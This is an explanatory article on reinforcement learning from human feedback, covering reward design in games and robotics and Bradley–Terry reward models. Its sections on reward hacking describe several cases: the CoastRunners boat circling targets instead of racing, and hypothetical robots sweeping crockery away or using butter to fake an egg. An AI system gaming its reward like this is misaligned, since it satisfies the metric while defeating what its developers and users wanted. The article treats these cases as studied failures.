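# Learned rewards in place of scores: reinforcement learning from human feedback in language and robotics

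## Reinforcement learning and tasks that have no score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on a reward that comes from people's judgements. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number for how well it did, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the number. In RLHF, people look at samples of the system's behaviour and pick the better ones, and a neural network learns from their choices to produce the number. The method became widely known through chatbots. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes the announcement of ChatGPT, in which OpenAI named RLHF as its training method. But RLHF began in robotics and games, where the reason for inventing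 it is easier to see.

### The loop

Lambert introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. At each step it receives an *observation*, the current temperature, and takes an *action*, turning the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools according to physics that the thermostat cannot change. The *reward* is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* gives each action a probability for each observation. These probabilities start near 50% and change with training.

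Suppose that a step of heating adds two degrees and a step without heating loses one. Starting from 65°F, the sequence on, on, off, on takes the room to 67, 69, 68 and 70 degrees, and the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1. That record of observations and actions is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards, here 3, is its *return*. The sequence off, off, on, on gives 64, 63, 65 and 67 degrees and a return of 0. Many systems give later rewards less weight, multiplying the reward $r_t$ at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

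$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the first trajectory's return drops from 3 to about 2.44. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest average return over the trajectories that chance might produce.

Several families of algorithm pursue that aim, and the one that matters most here is the policy gradient. The policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. Training runs it for a batch of trajectories, works out the return of each, and shifts the weights so that the actions in high-return trajectories become more probable:

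$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t) \right]$$

Here $J$ is the average return, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The return sets how far to move. Programmers usually subtract the average return first. In the thermostat example, with returns of 3 and 0, every action of the good run gets a push of +1.5 and every action of the bad run a push of −1.5. The update is crude because it discourages even the sensible actions in a bad run, such as switching the heater on at 63°F. Over thousands of runs such errors tend to average out, since sensible actions turn up more often in good runs than in bad ones.

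The reward enters this formula only as a number. The algorithm does not need the reward's derivative or depend on how the reward was produced, so a learned reward can replace a programmed one without changing the rest of the algorithm. The algorithm does need a reward for every trajectory the policy produces, and there may be millions of them.

### Pong and the scrambled egg

In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, that demand takes almost no effort to meet. The game's code registers when the ball gets past a paddle, so a training program can read the score, give +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, and run all night without human supervision.

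Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels, joint angles and forces at the fingers, and it isn't clear how anyone would write that function. If the reward rose as the camera detected fewer objects on the table, the robot could earn the maximum by sweeping the crockery onto the floor. If the robot were rewarded for yellow in the pan, it could earn the reward with a pat of butter. Christiano and colleagues warned that such simple approximations often lead to behaviour that maximises the reward without giving people what they wanted, which is usually called reward hacking.

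Adding detail to the reward function does not reliably help. An untrained system learns very little if its only reward comes when the table is clean, so engineers add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that shaping often creates more loopholes, because the extra terms reward things that usually accompany success but have no value in themselves.

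Even where a programmer can detect every event that matters, the reward for each may be arbitrary, because people can rank the outcomes but have to make up the numbers. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study of medical treatment whose designers assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. There is no medical reason to choose that exact number, and a different one might lead to a different treatment. Their other example is football, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much.

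### Four ways to convey a goal

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) ranked four ways of instructing a learning system by the expertise each requires. Writing a reward, which means putting a value on every situation the system might get into, ranked as the most demanding.

A person who cannot write a reward function may still be able to perform the task. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the person demonstrates the task and the system learns to take the same action in the same situation, without needing a reward. But the person has to perform the task well while controlling the robot's body. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, noted that many robots have more actuators than a simple control interface can handle, and that some tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter, need an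 expert at the controls. Demonstrating a task for a swarm of robots is harder still. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, observed that a person can hardly impersonate one robot in a swarm, and usually doesn't know what that robot should do, because the goal concerns the whole swarm.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to find a reward under which the demonstrated actions would have been the best available, and then trains a policy on that reward. The reward can also apply in situations the demonstrator never met. However, many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward that is the same everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so the algorithms need further assumptions. Akrour and colleagues describe versions that require the expert's actions to beat the alternatives by some margin, and that build the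 reward from a few features people have picked beforehand, such as a car's average speed and how often it leaves the road. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a driver who tailgates may not want a self-driving car to do the same.

Judging requires less of a person than any of these. The person watches what the system does and says whether it is good, or which of two attempts is better. Someone who can't cook can still tell a scrambled egg from a burnt one. Knox and Stone argued that anyone who can judge the overall quality of behaviour should be able to give useful feedback, however hard the task is to perform. Christiano and colleagues' first requirement for their method was that it should work on tasks where people can only recognise the behaviour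 they want.

Judging demands less of a person than demonstrating, but it also provides less information. A demonstration may contain thousands of actions, while the answer to a question with two options carries one bit at most. Akrour and colleagues described in 2014 how feedback goes wrong at both ends of training. At the beginning all the attempts look equally hopeless, and near the end they are so close in quality that people easily rank them in the wrong order. The person can instead correct an attempt, which takes more skill than ranking but less than a full demonstration. Developers can also combine these methods, and those who train language models generally begin with demonstrations and then move on to judgements.

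### RLHF in three steps

Christiano and colleagues judged it too expensive to have a person reward the system directly, because the reinforcement learning systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. RLHF instead uses a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from a limited number of human judgements to predict what people would prefer in cases nobody has judged.

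1. The current policy produces behaviour, and people, the *evaluators*, judge samples of it, most often by comparing two at a time.
2. Training fits the reward model to those comparisons, so that the preferred sample of each pair tends to get the higher reward. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, links the rewards to the probability of each choice.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy in the ordinary way, with the predicted reward $\hat r$ in place of a programmed one.

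The loop can then repeat, because the improved policy does things that nobody has judged yet. Christiano and colleagues ran the three steps at the same time, and their evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

Language models fit this scheme with some simplifications, which Lambert sets out. The observation is a prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the reward model gives one number for the whole. In the standard set-up the answer has no influence on the next prompt, so a trajectory is a single step and there is no future to discount. The policy doesn't start from random behaviour, as the thermostat did. It starts as a model that has already learned from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers, and developers want to keep those abilities. They therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting point,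 the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In this expression $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the rate of the charge. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities $P$ has moved from another, $Q$:

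$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Consider a model that can answer only yes or no, with a starting probability of 0.5 for each. If training raises the probability of yes to 0.6, the divergence is $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about 0.02. At 0.9 it is about 0.37. If the starting probability of yes were only 0.01, raising it to 0.5 would give a divergence of about 1.61. Making a rare answer common therefore produces a much larger divergence than shifting probability among answers that were already fairly likely. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. It also depends on direction, because going from 0.9 to 0.5 gives 0.51, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 gives 0.37.

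### Before 2017

In 2009, Knox and Stone built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an early relative of RLHF. A trainer watched the system and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. A linear model learned to predict these signals, and the system took whichever action had the highest predicted approval. It did not add up future approval into a return, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects before praising it.

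Nine people trained Tetris players in this way. By the third game, their systems cleared about 66 lines on average. A comparison algorithm that learned from the game's score cleared 5 at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other algorithms that used the score eventually did far better, and one cleared more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the system's play any further. The linear model may have limited performance as much as the trainers did.

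Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In Akrour and colleagues' version, a robot demonstrated a policy and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. The robot then fitted an estimate of policy quality to the rankings and used it to find a new policy to try. The other group, Fürnkranz and colleagues, had the system learn to rank the actions available in a given situation. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added an algorithm that chose the demonstration whose ranking it estimated would be most useful. On two small simulated problems, driving a car out of a valley and planning a cancer treatment, it learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen rankings. By 2014 Akrour and colleagues had extended the method to allow for the user's mistakes and used it to program Nao, a small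 humanoid robot.

These were small problems, and Akrour's estimates of quality were linear. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks instead, and moved to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games. They also showed their evaluators clips of a second or two, whereas Akrour's experts had watched whole trajectories. With the shorter clips, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. The name RLHF came later, in work on language models in 2021 and 2022.

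## What the reward was in Atari, Go, StarCraft and Dota

In the games that made reinforcement learning famous, a program computed the reward from one or more of three kinds of signal. A *win signal* is only the result of a finished game. A *score* is the running count of points that a game's designers created for human players. A *shaped reward* adds rewards that the AI system's developers chose to give for progress. The best-known systems for Atari, Go, StarCraft and Dota used different mixtures of these, and the reward came close to being the goal itself only in Go.

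### Atari: changes in the score, clipped

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari games from screen images. Its reward at each step was the change in the game's score (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Apart from the images and the reward, the system received only the list of possible actions and a signal when the game ended.

DQN does not use the policy gradient. Its network estimates, for each action $a$ in situation $s$, the discounted sum of the rewards to come, written $Q(s,a)$. After each step, training moves the estimate towards the target

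$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new situation. Because the target contains the estimate for the next situation, the effect of a reward spreads backwards, over many updates, to the actions that led to it. In some games those actions come thousands of steps earlier.

Before using the rewards in this formula, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged, because Atari scores differ enormously in scale. The highest scores run from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). The size of each update depends on the gap between target and estimate, so a learning rate that suits one game can ruin learning in another. With the rewards clipped, the same settings worked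 for all seven games in the experiment. After 10 million frames of training per game, which is at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second, DQN achieved higher unclipped scores than all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Clipping meant that the first successful Atari system trained on a rough substitute for the score, even though the score itself was available. This makes no difference in Pong, where every point is already worth 1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 10, but after clipping each counts as 1. A system choosing between one such ghost and two pellets will therefore prefer the pellets, which are worth only 20 points. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues observed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that clipping makes the system maximise the frequency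 of rewards instead of their sum, which sometimes leads to a qualitatively different way of playing. They proposed rescaling the training targets as learning goes on, so that the system could train on the true score. Later Atari systems mostly compress the targets with a mathematical function instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### A high score without finishing the race

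The score can also be a poor substitute for what people want from a game. Most people would say that the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets beside the route, not by moving along it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained a system on that score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing. The system found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, and it timed each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

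The learning algorithm and the code that counted the points both worked correctly. The game's designers had written the score for people who already knew they were in a race and would treat the targets as a bonus to collect along the way, but the system had only the points to learn from. OpenAI suggested a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

### Go: only the result

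In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program received this reward only at the end of a game, which could last up to 722 moves.

The system learned from this single number by predicting it. For any position, its neural network produced a probability for each move, $p$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. Before each move, a tree search used the network to explore 1,600 continuations and arrived at a better set of move probabilities, $\pi$. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

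$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p$$

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing. Here $z$ is the actual result, seen from the side of the player to move. The first part of the formula pulls the forecast towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's choice of moves towards the choice the search made. After enough games, the forecast became a good judge of unfinished positions, and the search could use it to choose moves long before the end. AlphaGo Zero thus made its own intermediate signal out of final results, and nobody had to decide what capturing a stone was worth.

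AlphaGo Zero began training by playing random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network played 29 million games in 40 days.

Even in Go, the developers had to make some decisions about the reward, though these departed only slightly from the goal of winning. The scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries between territories are settled, and a beginner making random moves leaves many such boards. During training, Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any board. They also let the program resign games that looked lost, to save computation, so some of the results were forecasts. To check these forecasts, they had the program play a tenth of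 its games to the end without resigning, and they set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game it could have won.

When a Go program is rewarded only for winning, a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty, and programs trained this way often play wasteful moves once they are safely ahead. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) instead trained an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero to maximise the difference in points on a small 9×9 board. After 1.4 million games it had stopped improving and was much weaker than a similar program trained on wins. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, beat it 14 games to 1. Several times the program lost from a balanced position because it attacked recklessly for more points instead of playing for a narrow win. This was a single training run on a small board, and other programs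 have successfully used the score as a secondary target. But this behaviour is to be expected, because a player who maximises the average margin should accept some risk of losing in exchange for a chance of winning by a lot.

### StarCraft: winning, with human play as a guide

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and control hundreds of units in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar on a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They did not discount the reward, so a win counted in full even after thousands of actions.

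On its own that reward was almost useless. AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a policy that starts at random will practically never build an army and use it well, so it gets no hint that doing so wins games. Vinyals and colleagues brought in human play in three places:

- *The starting point.* Before any reinforcement learning, the network learned to imitate the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%.
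- *A penalty.* Throughout reinforcement learning, a KL penalty like the one in language-model training kept the system close to the imitation policy.
- *Extra rewards.* In many games the system received a strategy taken from a human game, described by the first 20 units and buildings and by everything the player had built in the whole game. It earned additional reward for staying close to that strategy. Each type of extra reward was switched on a quarter of the time.

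To measure what the human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions of AlphaStar on one map, with one of the three StarCraft races, and added the components one at a time. They rated each version on an Elo scale, where a larger gap between two players means the stronger one is more likely to win.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
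| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, the weakest built-in computer opponent, "Very Easy", rates 418. A system trained on wins and losses alone reached only 149. Starting from imitation helped greatly, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points unless the penalty kept the policy close to human play. A longer run without human data might have scored higher, since these experiments were much shorter than the main one. Still, DeepMind's own summary of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), puts the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost nil.

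The KL penalty and the strategy rewards depend on how closely the system's play resembles human play, not on whether it wins. A system that found a better but less humanlike way to play would therefore lose reward for using it. Vinyals and colleagues accepted this drawback so that the system could reach the win reward. They also tested the finished system without giving it any strategy to follow.

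A win signal also depends on the opponent. If a system plays only against its latest self, it can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat its current strategy while forgetting how to beat an old one. AlphaStar trained in a league of current and past versions. In about half of its games, a main agent $A$ met an earlier player $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - \Pr[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^{k}$$

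for some positive $k$. With $k = 2$, an opponent that $A$ beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten, and one that it always beats never comes up. Other members of the league, called exploiters, trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. The main exploiters usually played only against the current main agents, so the reward for winning taught them to beat those agents and not to play well in general. The choice of opponents was therefore part of the objective, even though the reward for each match stayed the same.

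The full run lasted 44 days and trained 12 agents, each playing 16,000 matches at a time. The final version rated above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's public server, up from above 84% for the imitation policy alone.

### Dota: a table of weights

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made some 20,000 decisions for each hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say plainly that their goal was to win against professionals and that in practice they maximised something else. Team members who knew the game drew up a table of good and bad events and gave each a number. These are some of them:

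| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Death of the team's courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | That hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
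| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |

Killing an enemy brings gold and experience. Berner and colleagues thought these made a kill too valuable, so they gave the kill itself a negative reward to offset part of the gain. They designed other rewards in similar detail. Two-thirds of the reward for destroying a barracks arrives gradually as the building loses health, and the last third arrives when it falls. Health counts for more when a hero has little left. Losing the first half of a hero's health lowers the reward by about 0.56, and losing the second half lowers it by about 1.44.

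The raw numbers then went through three adjustments. Dota is a zero-sum game, in which whatever helps one team hurts the other, so each hero's reward $\rho_i$ was reduced by the average reward of the five enemies:

$$\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in \text{enemies}} \rho_j$$

Heroes also grow much stronger as a game goes on, and collect more of everything. Without a correction, the late game would have dominated training. Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that shrinks with the time $T$ since the start:

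$$\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i \times 0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}}$$

A barracks that falls after 30 minutes is therefore worth about 1.3 instead of 6, while a win is still worth 5. The last adjustment, "team spirit", set how far the heroes shared their rewards. With $\bar\rho$ as the team's average and $\tau$ between 0 and 1, each hero received

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero collects 100 gold, worth a reward of 0.6, and the other four earn nothing. With a team spirit of $\tau = 0.3$, the first hero receives 0.456 and each of the others receives 0.036. At $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.12. Full sharing matches the goal, since the team wins or loses together, but it makes learning noisy because each hero also receives reward for what its teammates did. OpenAI Five began training at $\tau = 0.3$ and ended at $\tau = 1$.

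The discount shows how much training depended on the intermediate rewards. Berner and colleagues describe it as a time horizon, which they lengthened from one minute to 14 over the course of training. At a horizon of three minutes, with $\gamma = 0.9993$ per decision, the reward for a win 20,000 decisions away shrinks by a factor of more than a million. At that setting, the prospect of winning could hardly affect how the heroes played the opening, so the rewards for gold, experience and survival had to guide their play instead.

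Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment without the table, rewarding the system only for winning or losing. They lengthened the horizon to an hour, so that nearly half of the final reward still counted at the start of a game. To their surprise, the system learned to play. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of the time. The system reached 155. Their hand-programmed bot, which could beat beginners, rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rated 254. Learning from wins alone took far more games to reach a given level, and the system played worse early in a game than in the fights near its end. Because the run was small, the gap between 155 and 254 does not measure how much the table helped at full scale. The experiment does show that the system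 could learn to play without the table, whereas AlphaStar learned next to nothing without human data.

The main run took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at $10^{15}$ operations a second. The system learned from about two million frames every two seconds. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 heroes.

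### When shaping leaves the goal alone

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published it in 1999. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each situation is, and rewards only changes in it:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short proof. When the extra terms are added up over a trajectory of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, everything in the middle cancels:

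$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy does not affect the starting situation $s_0$. The other term goes to zero if the trajectory never ends and the potential is bounded. In a game that ends, the designer can set the potential of every final position to zero. Shaping then adds the same constant to every policy's return, so the best policy does not change.

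If a boat circles three places with potentials 0, 1 and 2, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its three moves earn 0.9, 0.8 and −2. With discounting, the total is 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0. Some moves earn a positive reward, but as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, no policy can raise its return by going round the loop. In CoastRunners, each target gave points on every lap and no move subtracted them. DeepMind (2020) interprets this as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy from racing to circling.

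Berner and colleagues modelled their table loosely on potentials but note that the guarantee does not apply to it. For example, if the potential were the amount of gold a hero holds, spending it would reduce the hero's reward, but in OpenAI Five's table a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it. In principle the heroes could have learned to collect rewards at the expense of winning, as the boat did, but evidently they did not do so to any great extent. The zero-sum subtraction may have helped, since a team that prolongs the game also gives its opponents time to collect rewards.

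### What a programmed reward supplies

The four rewards differed greatly in how closely they matched their goals. AlphaGo Zero's reward was almost exactly its goal, and AlphaStar's was its goal plus rewards for imitating people. DQN used a coarse version of the game's score, which may or may not capture the point of the game, and OpenAI Five used a proxy that its developers built by hand. But all four were code, which gave them advantages that a reward based on human judgement has to replace or do without.

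The rewards in these games took very little computation. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in three days of training. A person who took ten seconds to decide who had won each game would have needed about 13,600 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. OpenAI Five needed a reward for every decision in a game, which people could not have calculated by hand.

Code also computes a reward for any situation the policy produces. Early in training, these include positions that no competent player would reach, and Tromp–Taylor scoring still determines a winner. A reward model is trained only on examples that people judged, so its output for anything else is an extrapolation that may be wrong. A fixed rule also stays the same while the policy changes. A given final board has the same winner on the fortieth day of training as on the first, so a rise in reward against a fixed opponent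 reflects a change in play rather than in the standard. OpenAI Five's reward was a little less stable because Dota's publisher kept changing the game and the developers adjusted the rewards slightly in response.

In Go, StarCraft and Dota, a system could practise against itself because the result of each game was reliable and easy to compute. Both sides of every game produce training data, and the opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner always has an opponent of about the right strength. The rules determine who won, so no person has to be good enough to judge the moves.

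OpenAI Five's hand-built reward was also much less risky than it looks, because the goal was to win and a program could check for that at any time. Throughout training, separate computers played the current version against a pool of 83 reference opponents and updated its rating from the results. If the weights in the table had led the heroes to hoard gold and lose, the rating would have fallen within hours. In CoastRunners the score was both the reward and the measure of success, and the boat scored higher than people did, so somebody had to watch it to find out that it wasn't racing.

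## Inferring a reward from comparisons

A game's code computes the reward directly, but RLHF has to estimate it from people's choices. This requires an assumption about how an unobservable reward produces those choices. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rate items from paired comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose an evaluator watches two segments, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The model gives each segment a positive strength $w$ and assumes that the evaluator chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total:

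$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}$$

A segment twice as strong as its rival wins two times out of three. Rewards can be negative, however, and they add up over the steps of a segment. Christiano and colleagues therefore set the strength to $w = e^{R}$, where $R$ is the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over the segment. This is always positive, and each extra unit of reward multiplies it by the same factor. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{R_1}$ gives

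$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If two segments have equal rewards, evaluators prefer each half the time. If the first segment's reward is higher by 1, they prefer it 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings work the same way.

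Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big[ \mu_1 \ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \ln P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big]$$

The sum runs over all comparisons. The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the evaluator chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs of segments that the evaluator could not compare.

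Suppose the reward model scores the first segment 1 higher than the second, which means it predicts a 73% chance that the evaluator will choose the first. The comparison adds $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, to the loss if the evaluator chooses the first segment, and $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, if the evaluator chooses the second. Training then adjusts the gap between the scores in proportion to the prediction error, which is 0.27 for the first choice and 0.73 for the second. The first choice widens the gap and the second narrows it. If evaluators prefer the first segment 73% of the time, these adjustments cancel out on average and the gap stays at 1. The size of a learned reward difference thus depends on how often people make each choice.

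The model does not allow for careless mistakes. If two segments' total rewards differ by 10, it predicts that an evaluator will pick the worse one only once in about 22,000 comparisons. A single mistake would therefore add about 10 to the loss and could distort the learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the answer. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the same mistake adds only about 3.

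### Comparisons instead of scores

Christiano and colleagues asked evaluators to compare segments because people found it much easier to compare them consistently than to score them consistently, especially on the simulated robots. An alternative would be to have evaluators give each segment a mark out of ten and train the reward model to predict the marks.

They also found that comparisons had a benefit unrelated to human inconsistency. In one experiment, they trained the reward model on each segment's true total reward, which a program supplied. On the simulated robots, this worked much worse than training on comparisons, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that the network had trouble predicting them. In Atari, where they had clipped the rewards, neither method was consistently better.

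### What the comparisons leave open

Only the difference $R_1 - R_2$ enters the formula. Adding the same amount to every segment's reward would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine that amount. Christiano and colleagues set the average of the learned reward to zero.

This is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it can ruin training if the policy influences when an episode ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the system reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged. But each step now gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their experiments on such tasks, rewards learned with the Bradley–Terry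 formula performed catastrophically without a workaround. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, make all episodes the same length.

Comparisons also give little information about which step in a segment earned the reward, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A three-step segment with a total reward of 3 may have earned 1 at each step or all 3 at the last. The reward model can distinguish these cases only if the same steps also appear in other segments.

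The comparisons must also connect the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed set of items, which is that however one divides them into two groups, each group needs at least one win over the other. If one group won every time, increasing the difference in reward between the groups would always lower the loss, so the difference would never settle at a finite value. Evaluators of language models usually compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices do not directly show how answers to different prompts compare. The reward model has to infer this from similarities between the texts.

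The scale of the rewards comes from the *link function*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, the link is the logistic function. If developers assumed a link twice as steep, the same choices would produce rewards half as large. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change which policy is best in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can when developers subtract a KL penalty, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty's rate $\beta$.

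Some newer reward models also estimate how uncertain each answer's reward is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons cannot determine the additive constant or the scale of the rewards in these models. The scale is undetermined because multiplying every reward and every uncertainty by the same number changes no prediction. The paper proposes adding absolute judgements. If the data also include how likely each answer is to exceed a lower and a higher threshold, they determine its reward and uncertainty.

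### Why the link matters

The logistic link is a convention, and a different link can reverse a decision. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 95% of the time. Under the logistic link, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. A's reward is therefore 3 higher than C's, which predicts the observed 95%, so the three figures are consistent.

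Now suppose a system can either produce B for certain or take a gamble that produces A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. If we set B's reward to 0, A's reward is 1 and C's is −2. The gamble's expected reward is then $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$, so B is better.

But the true link may have a different shape. It might reach 73% at a difference of 1, climb steeply to 88% at 1.2, and then rise slowly to 95% at 2.2. This link also increases throughout and fits all three figures, but the gaps are now 1 and 1.2. The gamble is then worth $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.12$, so it beats B.

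| Assumed link | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.2 | B |
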